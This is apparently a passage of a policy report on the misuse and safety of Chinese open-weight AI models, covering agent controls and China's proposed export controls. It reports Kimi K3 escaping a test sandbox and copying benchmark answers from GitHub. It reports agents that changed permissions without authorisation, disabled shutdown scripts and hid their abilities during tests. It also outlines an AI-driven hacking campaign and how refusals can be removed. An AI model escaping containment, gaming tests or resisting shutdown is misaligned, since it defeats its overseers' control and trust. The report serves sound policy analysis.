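Kimi K3 also escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing software, in a widely reported incident in the summer of 2026. Frontier Security, an American start-up, ran the test, which it had built with Inspect, a software framework from UK AISI. Reports in The Standard and by Ding and Anderson in Bloomberg both wrongly describe the incident as an escape from a UK AISI sandbox.

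eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* explains that the network settings had left a way out to the internet. K3 used it to download the test's official files from GitHub and searched them for the answers, which spared it from solving the challenges. It did not attack any outside system.

*Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) describes a dispute over what caused the escape. Frontier Security blamed the model's lack of internal guardrails, while UK AISI blamed the tester's configuration. Both explanations can be true, because a properly closed sandbox would have contained K3, and a model with internal guardrails might not have exploited the gap.

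The incident is evidence about control, meaning whether an AI system stays within the limits people set for it. Nobody had altered K3's weights or asked it to leave the sandbox. In safeguard removal, by contrast, a person who wants harmful help changes the model so that it obeys. A model could have either problem without the other, for example by refusing every question about weapons but still cheating on a test.

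Openness makes a control problem harder to fix but doesn't cause it. Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments that same summer and, unlike K3, attacked other organisations.

### Real attacks with DeepSeek models

The best-documented misuse of a Chinese model began on 17 October 2026. The American security company CrowdStrike attributes it to Vapor Panda, a spying group it links to China, in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, according to a CrowdStrike finding quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence and semiconductor firms.

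CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations, where they installed software that let them return. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) gives a much larger count of about 140 compromised targets, taken from the company's comments to the news site CyberScoop. That count is higher because it also includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded.

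The group used ARTEX, an open-source program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion into tasks for several AI agents. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), a person chose the targets and goals and stepped in at important decisions, while the model selected the commands. When one route failed, the agents tried another.

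People still supplied much of what was used in an attack on a Greek government body. The operator gave the agent a 2022 file from the organisation's mail server containing keys that had probably never been changed. The agent used the keys to pose as an administrator and read people's mail. It then found network settings in a sent message and combined them with another key, which the operator said had come from a 2024 leak, to reach the internal network.

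CrowdStrike did not name the Greek organisation. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* links the case to an attack on Greece's foreign ministry. The head of the country's cybersecurity authority has attributed that attack to a known Chinese group.

The model mainly added speed and scale. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a person typing can enter up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. He also told Korean reporters that AI does not necessarily create a new kind of attack, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. Organisations can still detect these attacks if they monitor their systems around the clock.

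Press accounts of the campaign don't mention any alteration of DeepSeek's weights. It is also uncertain whether Vapor Panda downloaded the weights, though Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the group may have run models on computers it controlled. In that case DeepSeek had no way to see the attack, whereas if the group used DeepSeek's own service, the company could in principle have noticed and closed the account.

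The group may have had no reason to alter the model. In an alert on 13 November 2026, the FBI wrote that Chinese models were the most common in the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that investigators had analysed, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the FBI's reasons were that the models were capable, fairly cheap and had a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". That describes an unaltered model that either never had a relevant safeguard or had one that failed when the user gave an innocent explanation.

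Other attackers used ARTEX against customers of a cloud backup service and against South Korean financial institutions, from which they took personal information on about 67,000 people. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the abuse, but copies and a commercial version continued to circulate, as copies of a withdrawn open-weight model would.

In August, NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reported findings from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm that had obtained scripts and logs from hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese government. One group used DeepSeek to write exploit code, and another used it to collect internet addresses and map a company's websites. TeamT5 said such groups had more than doubled their attacks since adopting AI, though other causes may have contributed.

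TeamT5 had not recorded any incident involving Kimi K3 and thought the model was too expensive for hackers to run. This supports the view that large models' hardware requirements prevent some misuse, at least for a while. It also means the most capable Chinese open model does not necessarily cause the most harm.

### Rival testers, closed models and missing cases

Much of this evidence comes from organizations with an interest in the result. CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks it describes. NIST's announcement of the 2025 tests quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese open-weight models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well.

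These interests are a good reason to be careful with the framing, but not to dismiss the results. CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. In 2025 it said DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI also fixed its set of tests before seeing how V4 Pro performed, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model correctly. It placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's self-reported results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's finding makes the model look less dangerous, although a rival might also like to find a Chinese model inferior.

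Researchers in China can also repeat these tests on the same published weights. The FBI, CrowdStrike and TeamT5 all found that attackers who were linked to China or used ARTEX often chose DeepSeek in real attacks, though the three organizations may have drawn on some of the same cases.

Attackers misuse closed models as well. TeamT5 found that one group used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company, and another security firm found that a seller of hacking software consulted ChatGPT. Some attackers combine open and closed models. Deepwatch describes a campaign against Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan in which suspected Chinese state hackers used DeepSeek V4-Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

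Closed weights seem to make misuse harder, but they don't prevent it. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said hackers wanted Western models but had to work much harder to get around their guardrails. Two of the attackers' reasons for choosing DeepSeek, low cost and weak guardrails, would attract them to a closed model too. Only the freedom to customise a model and run it privately depends on open weights, and the public record doesn't show how much attackers value this compared with the price.

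Public cases almost certainly undercount misuse. A model on a criminal's own computer sends no records to its developer, and TeamT5 said it couldn't always tell which model the hackers had used. Several cases came to light only because the people involved were careless. In the ChatGPT case, for example, someone had left thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive. Investigators also look hardest at attacks on governments and large companies, so a fraudster who uses a private model to write better scam letters may never appear in any report.

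The missing cases make it impossible to estimate how common misuse is, or how much of it involves altered weights. They also don't justify assuming that altered models are already widespread, since an attacker who can get help from the unaltered version has little reason to spend time changing it.

### Flaw propagation or malicious models

TC260's 2025 framework warned that a base model's flaws would spread to the products built on it, and that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The evidence for the first warning is stronger. CAISI's hijacking test found that agents built on DeepSeek's models shared a serious weakness. A company that builds a customer service agent on R1-0528 could therefore expose its customers to theft without altering the model or intending any harm. However, the test was a simulation, and CAISI did not trace a real theft to the weakness.

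The warning about malicious models is plausible, because fine-tuning removes refusals cheaply and criminals clearly want AI that will help them. But none of the recorded attacks is a confirmed case of someone retraining a Chinese open-weight model for crime. The attackers mostly seem to have used DeepSeek with little or no modification.

Deliberate misuse has nevertheless caused far more documented harm than accidental flaws, and TC260's two warnings don't quite match how it has happened. With hacking, a developer's first problem is that the official model already helps attackers. Stronger refusals would at least make attackers work to remove them. Ding and Anderson report that some Chinese companies have gone further and begun to reduce their models' offensive abilities.

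## The 2026 framework (version 3.0)

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week and about a month before the Vapor Panda attacks began. TC260 now says more directly that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. It also pays far more attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. The controls it recommends for agents can protect organisations that build on open-weight models, but do little to restrain someone who has altered such a model.

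OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* (2026), a Korean commentary, reports that 26 research institutes, universities and companies worked on the framework. According to Xinhua, it keeps the order of the earlier versions, with a list of risks followed by technical countermeasures and broader governance measures.

### A clause on removable safeguards

Clause 2.1.1(b), on unreliable safety mechanisms, is the most important passage for open-weight models. TC260 writes that people may remove, weaken or bypass (解除、削弱或绕过) the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that no update or repair can reach all copies.

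Version 2.0 warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, which implied that the original safeguards wouldn't stop them. Version 3.0 states this weakness explicitly, and its wording also covers users with no criminal purpose, such as a firm that accidentally weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on customer records.

The phrase "remove, weaken or bypass" covers both fine-tuning and jailbreaking, which need different defences. A model trained to resist jailbreaking prompts might still be vulnerable to an hour of fine-tuning. Because TC260 puts both in one sentence, a developer could fix the easier problem and claim to have addressed the clause.

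The point about repairs is at least as important. It implies that the most useful precautions are those a developer takes before release, although the clause itself only describes the risk.

In the same clause, TC260 criticises closed models, saying that their developers alone design the safety mechanisms, that outsiders can't easily audit the rules and users can't adjust them, and that the mechanisms are poor at telling one situation from another. The last complaint fits what Hugging Face's investigators found after the July break-in, when restricted American models were less useful to them.

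The framework lists the faults of open and closed models together, which suits a government that promotes open models, but the faults aren't equally serious. A closed model that refuses a legitimate question mostly inconveniences the person asking, who can often use another model, while an open model without safeguards can harm people who have never used it. TC260 also criticises closed models because users can't customise their safety mechanisms, but users who can customise these mechanisms can also remove them.

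TC260 lists removable safeguards among the inherent risks, meaning defects or weaknesses in the technology itself. In version 1.0, the problem did not fit clearly into either the inherent risks or the risks of use. The new classification makes it harder for a developer to argue that only the person who removes the safeguards is at fault. However, the clause doesn't mention that person or the crime that may follow.

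### Tampering, hidden knowledge and cyberattacks

TC260 warns in clause 2.1.1(c) that attackers may insert malicious instructions to bypass a model's guardrails and make it produce illegal content. They may also tamper with the weights directly or plant a backdoor.

This improves on version 1.0, whose tampering clause listed only harms to a model's owner and to people who rely on it. But "attacker" still most naturally means someone who interferes with another person's model, not a criminal who downloads a model and alters his own copy.

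In clause 2.1.3(e), TC260 says that knowledge and sensitive information from the training data remain hidden in a model's parameters, and that users may extract them through leading questions or attacks. The clause mainly concerns leaks of personal and other data, but the same reasoning supports keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

The hacking clauses are more forceful than those in version 1.0. In 2.2.3(a), TC260 warns that attackers can carry out complex operations with commands in ordinary language, and can even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. The ARTEX attacks, which came soon after, fit much of this description.

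TC260 doesn't mention open models in that clause, so a reader has to combine it with 2.1.1(b) to see that a developer can't take back an openly released model that is good at hacking. Neither clause addresses a model that helps with attacks without being altered first, which was the main problem in the British tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

In version 3.0, TC260 still grades risks by application, level of intelligence and scale, so a company that publishes weights still can't know two of the three factors in advance. TC260 also still complains, in 2.1.4(c), that "certain countries" use export controls to cut off supplies, and it now lists services as well as chips, software and tools. In version 1.0, it recommended open-source technology as protection against such cut-offs, and this remains a reason for China not to restrict open releases too broadly.

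### Developers, hosting sites and people who alter models

Version 3.0 creates no legal duty for any of these groups. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told China Central Television (CCTV) that it is a yardstick regulators can use to judge companies, and that firms that follow it may also win more trust from customers (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026, Chinese transcript).

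The second incentive is weak for a developer that gives its weights away. A hospital may prefer a supplier that follows TC260's advice, but a criminal who downloads the model has no such preference. The first incentive could work better, because most large Chinese developers also run public services and need to stay on good terms with the CAC.

In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen also says that the framework calls for stronger management of "open-source ecosystem safety and supply chain safety". He gives no examples, so this could mean anything from checking programming tools for backdoors to deciding which models a company may publish. He also says that the strength of safety measures should depend on the specific risks, which would allow stricter treatment of a model that can attack computer networks than of one that only translates text.

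*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, says companies should build safety requirements into every step of a product's design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal.

The developer of an open-weight model gives up control of it at launch, and withdrawing it later means little more than deleting the download page. A company that took the advice seriously would therefore finish its most important tests before launch, including tests of the model with its refusals removed.

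Principle 1.3 calls for clear responsibilities for developers, service providers and users, among others. It doesn't list sites that host models or people who alter them. A hosting site might count as a service provider, although it may only store files. As under version 1.0, someone who alters a model could belong to any of the three groups.

Neither Wen nor the officials CNR quotes mention a test that a model must pass before its developer publishes the weights, a duty for hosting sites to remove dangerous altered copies, or any advice against removing safeguards. TC260 may still recommend some of these measures, since interviews simplify. But Wen was discussing open-source management, and a condition on releasing weights would have been an obvious example. Even if TC260 does recommend such a condition, a developer could legally ignore it unless a regulator adopted it or a binding standard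 included it.

The safety guidelines also keep the four stages of version 2.0, so publishing the weights still isn't a stage of its own.

### The missing tests

The CAC's data and technology centre helped write version 3.0. Wang Zhiwei, a division head there, told CCTV that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails.

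Tests for backdoors would mainly help companies that download components in good faith. The guardrail tests are more relevant to misuse, but their usefulness depends largely on how testers design them. "Guardrails" can mean filters that a company runs on its own servers, and even a perfect score for those would not measure how well a downloaded copy resists misuse.

A more useful test would measure how reliably a model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning. Testers could start from the question banks that companies build to meet the national standard for generative AI services and add questions about weapons and hacking.

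Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another of the drafting bodies, told CCTV that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks. This would make it harder for a company to pass by choosing easy questions. For open-weight models, however, the checks have to happen before the weights are published.

TC260 also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new technology under supervision and with some tolerance for mistakes. OhmyNews reports that these come with entry criteria for each sector and conditions for exempting companies from liability. A sandbox could let a few researchers attack a new model before its general release. It couldn't contain a public trial of an open-weight model, because people could download the weights and run the model outside the sandbox.

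### Why TC260 turned to agents

In the preface, TC260 writes that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that security risks in cyberspace are spreading to the physical world. It therefore lists agents and embodied AI, such as robots, as separate categories of application risk. Wen calls this a structural change in governance.

Agents had already caused trouble. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會* (2026), a report on the July conference in Shanghai, lists incidents since the start of the year: agents changed system permissions without authorisation, diverted a company's servers to mine cryptocurrency and emptied a safety chief's personal mailbox. TC260 describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems.

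These are mostly failures of control, like Kimi K3's escape from its sandbox, rather than cases of safeguard removal. TC260 connects the two problems in clause 2.2.3(c) and the box that follows. It warns that agents with a legitimate goal may launch cyberattacks on their own initiative, and that bypassing a safety mechanism can lead directly to real actions when an agent has access to networks and files.

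An altered model is more dangerous as part of an agent. A chatbot that no longer refuses requests can explain how to break into a mail server, but the user still has to do it. An agent built on the same model can run the commands, read the error messages and try again.

The framework's second appendix covers managing agent risks. It takes up about nine pages of the Chinese text, as many as the safety guidelines for all four stages together. According to OhmyNews, TC260 wants each agent to have a unique identity and only the access it needs (least privilege), and it wants a person to approve high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and shut down any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to how a company hires, authorises and dismisses staff.

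### Agent controls and altered models

A law-firm guide on Mondaq, *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*, shows how a company might apply similar controls. It recommends that the company record which user or department each agent acts for, and stop several agents from sharing one powerful account. When one agent calls on another, the second shouldn't automatically inherit all of the first one's access. Payments, deletions and bulk exports of data should require further authorisation or be carried out by a person. The guide also warns that employees may approve requests mechanically because they trust the machine.

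All of these controls assume that a company wants its agent to behave. The result is quite different when someone runs an altered model alone:

| Control | In a company | When someone runs an altered model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identity | The company can trace an action to a particular agent | The person can leave the agent unidentified or give it a stolen identity |
| Least privilege | A hijacked agent can reach only a few files and tools | The person decides what the agent can reach on their own computer |
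| Human approval | An employee can stop a payment or deletion | The person giving approval is the one who wants to cause harm |
| Revoked credentials | A retired agent loses access to the company's systems | The person can keep the agent running indefinitely |

TC260's advice is not binding, so this person doesn't have to use any of the controls. A binding rule would also be hard to enforce, because an agent on a private computer needn't report to anyone. Human approval is especially weak against deliberate misuse. In the Vapor Panda campaign, a person stepped in at important decisions, so the attackers already had a form of human oversight.

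However, the controls can still help when the victim applies them. If the Greek government body had replaced its old keys, for example, Vapor Panda's agent couldn't have used them to pose as an administrator. Least privilege would limit what an intruder could do with a stolen account. These protections work the same way whether or not the attacker's model is open or has been altered.

The controls are also a good response to flaw propagation. A company that has built an email assistant on DeepSeek's R1-0528, which did badly in CAISI's hijacking test, can let the assistant read messages but not send them. A hidden instruction to email a password to a stranger will then fail. TC260's 2025 countermeasure called only for assessing how flaws spread, whereas least privilege limits the damage from a flaw that is already there.

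Identity checks could eventually restrain some private users as well. If banks and online shops admitted only agents with a recognised identity, someone running an unidentified agent would find it harder to open hundreds of fraudulent accounts. OhmyNews reports that China has already issued a standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026. The prefix GB/Z marks a guidance document, which ranks below a recommended standard. In July China also proposed international cooperation to help agents recognise and work with one another. But a website that checks agents' identities may still admit an agent that imitates a human visitor, and such checks wouldn't stop an attacker who breaks into a network.

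### The May policy and the planned mandatory standard

The CAC and other government departments issued a policy on agents on 8 May 2026, four months before version 3.0. Its title translates roughly as "Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Agents". HK01 describes it as setting a "safety bottom line" and a "space for innovation". Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that China's 2026 guidelines, apparently this policy, define agents by their capacity for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution.

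The first part of the Mondaq guide, *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, says the policy divides risks into those inherent in agents, those from the supply chain and those that arise in use. Supply-chain risks are the most relevant to open weights. The guide's examples include models that have been tampered with, counterfeited or loaded with malicious code, and tools that secretly copy a company's emails to an attacker.

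The 2026 framework advises companies to keep a list of components, check where each one came from and stay on a specific version of it. This would help a company avoid a poisoned copy of a popular open-weight model, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from making one. A company that stays on one version may also miss a later one with stronger safeguards unless it reviews its choice regularly.

The Standard reported that a mandatory national standard on agent safety was being drafted in September 2026. That national standard could have more force. A company could face penalties for offering the public an agent that fails it, even if the company built the agent on another developer's model.

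The standard's definition of an agent will determine whether it affects the release of weights. An agent usually consists of a model and a program, such as ARTEX, that connects the model to tools. If the standard covers only the complete system, a developer that publishes weights alone may have no duties under it, much as it probably has none under the 2023 rules for public AI services.

The drafters could close this gap by setting requirements for models intended for agents. For example, a model might have to refuse to attack a system without evidence of the owner's permission, and keep refusing after a set amount of fine-tuning. With current techniques, many open-weight models would probably fail the second requirement. The drafters would then have to lower the standard or block those models' release, and blocking release would conflict with the state's support for open models.

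China appears to want more such standards soon. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. One of its officials said China intended to build in security measures during development. That is the right stage for open-weight models if the measures change the weights themselves and don't just add filters around them.

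### Proposals for a check before release

State media had suggested a more direct approach two months before version 3.0 came out. *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見* (2026), a commentary by the CCTV-run social media account Yuyuan Tantian, defends Chinese open models against American criticism but also says that supporting openness doesn't mean spreading every ability unconditionally.

People who work on AI policy, cited in the commentary, suggest that developers could release basic abilities openly and some frontier abilities in a limited way, while high-risk abilities would need access controls and safety tests. Developers would assess a model for dangerous abilities before release. After release, there would be systems for disclosing vulnerabilities, reporting major incidents and governing derived versions.

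This proposal fits the problem better than the agent controls do. Assessing models before release could stop a dangerous one from spreading, and governing derived versions could include asking hosting sites to remove those trained for crime. The proposal would still need a threshold for "dangerous" and someone with the power to delay a release. The commentary provides neither and isn't government policy.

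In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argues that a major security incident could change how Beijing manages open-weight releases. She expects that the government would then close off access and share little about what had happened. A sudden ban would keep later models out of circulation, but the model that caused the incident would already have been released.

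## The proposed export controls on AI models

On 16 October 2026, a month after TC260 released version 3.0, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, a draft rule that could stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. It would add 40 technologies to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Twenty-three of them concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

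The catalogue is binding, unlike TC260's frameworks. Companies may not export prohibited technology at all, and they need a licence to export restricted technology. The 2024 framework included a reminder that AI companies must obey such rules. The new draft of the catalogue mentions model weights, which were missing from the entries that lawyers applied to generative AI at the time of that framework.

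### A draft with one part in force

The ministries propose to prohibit 14 of the 40 additions and restrict the other 26, according to the Commerce Ministry's answers to press questions. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six prohibited and 17 restricted entries for AI.

The public could comment on the plan until 15 November, and Ding and Anderson still described it as a draft on 17 November. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law-firm briefing, it is not yet settled which technologies the final catalogue will cover or which activities companies must register in the meantime.

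The registration duty took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue replaces it. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. The duty also covers transfers they had begun but not finished. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration.

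Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registering isn't the same as obtaining a licence, and that the proposed bans are not yet in force. For now, a company could apparently register a technology on the prohibited list and then export it, unless another rule forbids this.

### The AI entries

These are the main AI entries, as Akin and the analyst Alex Colville summarise them:

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
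|---|---|
| AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to evade defences | Prohibited |
| Large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive legal category | Prohibited |
| High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Prohibited |
| Highly accurate systems for detecting deepfakes in cross-border data | Prohibited |
| Weights and other core technology of frontier models | Restricted |
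| Models trained on "important data", a lower category | Restricted |
| AI that finds vulnerabilities in software | Restricted |
| The most capable AI agents | Restricted |
| AI chip designs and very large computing clusters | Restricted |

The entry on malicious code addresses misuse most directly. Colville writes that it sets benchmarks for how often a system succeeds at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes and copying itself. Akin adds that the technology must be capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

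It is unclear whether a general-purpose model could fall under this entry. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think it may matter whether a system is specifically or mainly meant for a sensitive purpose. If the ministries ban only purpose-built attack tools, a general-purpose model that is good at hacking would not be covered. If they ban any model that reaches the benchmarks, developers could not publish such a model abroad under any licence, and the entry could become China's strongest measure against the misuse of open weights.

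The result would also depend on how testers measure success. A model that refuses to write malicious code would score badly and so look safe, even if an hour of fine-tuning would make it comply. None of the summaries mentions a requirement to remove a model's refusals before testing it.

Colville's list has no entry for models that help people make biological or chemical weapons. The ministries propose to ban exports of certain technologies involving pathogens, but those are biomedical techniques. A model that could help someone carry out such a technique would be controlled only for some other reason, such as its size.

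### Three tests for a frontier model

A model counts as frontier technology if it meets any one of three tests:

- It took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten.

The computing threshold is the same as the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 was thought to have reached it. ChinaTalk cites estimates by Epoch AI, an American research group, that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

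Many Chinese developers use the mixture-of-experts design, which lets them build very large models with training compute well below that threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. If a model had 3 trillion parameters, with 50 billion active for any one token, training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of the threshold, although the model easily meets the size criterion.

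Four Chinese models had more than two trillion parameters when ChinaTalk checked: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. More will probably follow. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could stop at 1.9 trillion to stay under the limit. DeepSeek had no model above the limit, although its models appeared most often in recorded attacks.

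The ranking test might still cover DeepSeek. It counts a top-ten ranking for overall performance, specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. The ministries don't name the leaderboards they will use. Colville notes that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, which Chinese state media often cite.

For an open-weight model, however, a ranking may come too late, because people usually have to use a model before anyone can rank it. If they are using downloaded weights, those weights are already public. The test can work only if the developer offers the model as a service first and publishes the weights later.

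The Straits Times describes the restriction as applying to models that were trained on "important data" and have either two trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats the training data as a separate ground for control, as do Colville and ChinaTalk. Under the newspaper's reading, a company could freely publish a model of any size if it avoided important data. The law firm's reading is more likely to be right, because the firm cites the draft's annex and explains its exceptions in detail. Under certain conditions, one exception covers models whose training data included no more than 0.1% important data, but these models are still subject to the three frontier tests.

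### Whether publishing weights is an export

The Commerce Ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Selling access to a model through a website, an app or an API doesn't count as an export, because the customer receives only the model's answers. Installing the model on servers abroad does, even if the Chinese company owns the servers.

The ministry didn't include publication on the internet in either list. But it promised "automatic licences" for open-sourcing AI technology, which implies that publishing is an export, since a company wouldn't otherwise need a licence. OhmyNews also concludes that publishing a new model counts as exporting technology but gets immediate approval.

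Companies' later actions support this. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, the CCTV-run account, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed both open-source releases and licensing abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The report doesn't identify the technologies. One may be DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently, which DeepSeek had open-sourced two days earlier. The companies may have registered out of caution, without being sure they had to.

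The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. That would make sense, since people download open weights without signing a contract.

Technology that is already public, through an open-source release or an academic paper, would be outside the controls. The published answers don't settle whether this exemption would cover a company that posts a new model on ModelScope, a Chinese website, and uploads it to Hugging Face, an American one, a week later. The company could argue that the model was already public when it uploaded it to Hugging Face. The ministry would presumably answer that the first posting was the export, because people abroad could download the model from ModelScope.

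### What an automatic licence may involve

The ministry says automatic licensing will basically let companies export as soon as they report. Colville cautions that China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports. It has used them for imported goods since 2004, mainly to monitor trade, and companies usually wait ten working days for one.

A similar wait would delay a model's release only slightly but allow time for some testing, since the British and American institutes published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability a week after its launch. But the ministry has given no indication in its answers that officials would test a model during this time, or refuse the licence because of a bad result.

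Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes the uncertainty for Indian businesses that use DeepSeek and Qwen. The exception for public technology should let them keep the versions they have. They are concerned about later versions, because access would depend on a procedure that the ministry has not yet described.

### Kimi K3 and a hypothetical successor

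Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is already public. Suppose the draft takes effect unchanged and Moonshot then finishes a successor with 3.5 trillion parameters:

| Question | Kimi K3 | Unreleased successor |
|---|---|---|
| At least two trillion parameters? | Yes | Yes |
| At least 10²⁶ operations? | No, on current estimates | Only if Moonshot used about five times the compute of the largest known Chinese runs |
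| In a global top ten? | Yes in July 2026, for frontend coding | Unknown until people outside the company can use it |
| Weights already public? | Yes | No |
| May Moonshot publish the weights? | It already has, and they are outside the controls | Yes, with an automatic licence, unless a prohibited entry applies |

K3 meets the size test, and a model needs to meet only one test to be covered. But the proposed rules wouldn't apply to K3's weights, because Moonshot has already published them. The rules could still apply to anything Moonshot has kept private, such as its training code or unpublished checkpoints (versions saved during training). Moonshot would need a licence to sell those to a foreign company.

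Moonshot would first have to check the successor against the prohibited entries. If the model reached the benchmarks for malicious code and the entry covered general-purpose models, Moonshot could not publish the weights abroad. It could perhaps retrain the model without that ability, or offer it only as a service. However, the ministry's exemption for services refers to restricted models, so it might not cover a prohibited one.

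If no ban applied, the successor would be restricted because of its size, and Moonshot would apply for an automatic licence. Moonshot introduced K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. If it had applied for such a licence on launch day and waited ten working days, it could have released them on 30 July, three days after its planned deadline.

The rules would treat altered copies of K3 differently depending on where someone made them. A person in Shanghai who removes K3's refusals and uploads the result might be exporting a new, unpublished model with more than two trillion parameters. Making and uploading the same altered copy in São Paulo would not be an export from China, though the weights would be just as dangerous.

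### What the controls are for

The Commerce Ministry presents the AI entries as a safety measure. It says non-state actors or malicious groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure. It also says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The proposed ban on such technology fits this explanation well.

The frontier entry fits it much less well. Ranking in the top ten for safety or training efficiency would bring a model under the restrictions, although neither makes it more useful to a criminal. The licensing arrangements also seem backwards for preventing misuse. A company that wants to install a restricted model for one foreign bank would presumably need an ordinary licence, while a company that releases the same weights to everybody would get an automatic licence. Yet a developer can hold the bank, a known customer, to a contract, which it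 can't do with everyone on the internet.

Others see the draft mainly as a way to protect technology in which China leads. A commentary in HK01 calls the listed technologies strategic assets and welcomes a shift from fearing foreign pressure to guarding what China already has. The catalogue's history supports this view. China added algorithms in 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold it to an American company. In July 2025 it added battery manufacturing. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) takes this addition as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in that field.

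The requirement to register changes of ownership also appears to be a response to Meta's agreement in December 2025 to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. The Chinese authorities later forced the companies to reverse the sale. According to ChinaTalk, a similar sale would need an export licence under the new catalogue even if the company had moved abroad.

The Chinese state can reasonably protect AI as an asset while automatically licensing companies to release model weights. The developer usually keeps the training data, the code and much of the know-how needed to make the next model, all of which a foreign buyer would get by taking over the company. The state also gains influence when people abroad build on Chinese models.

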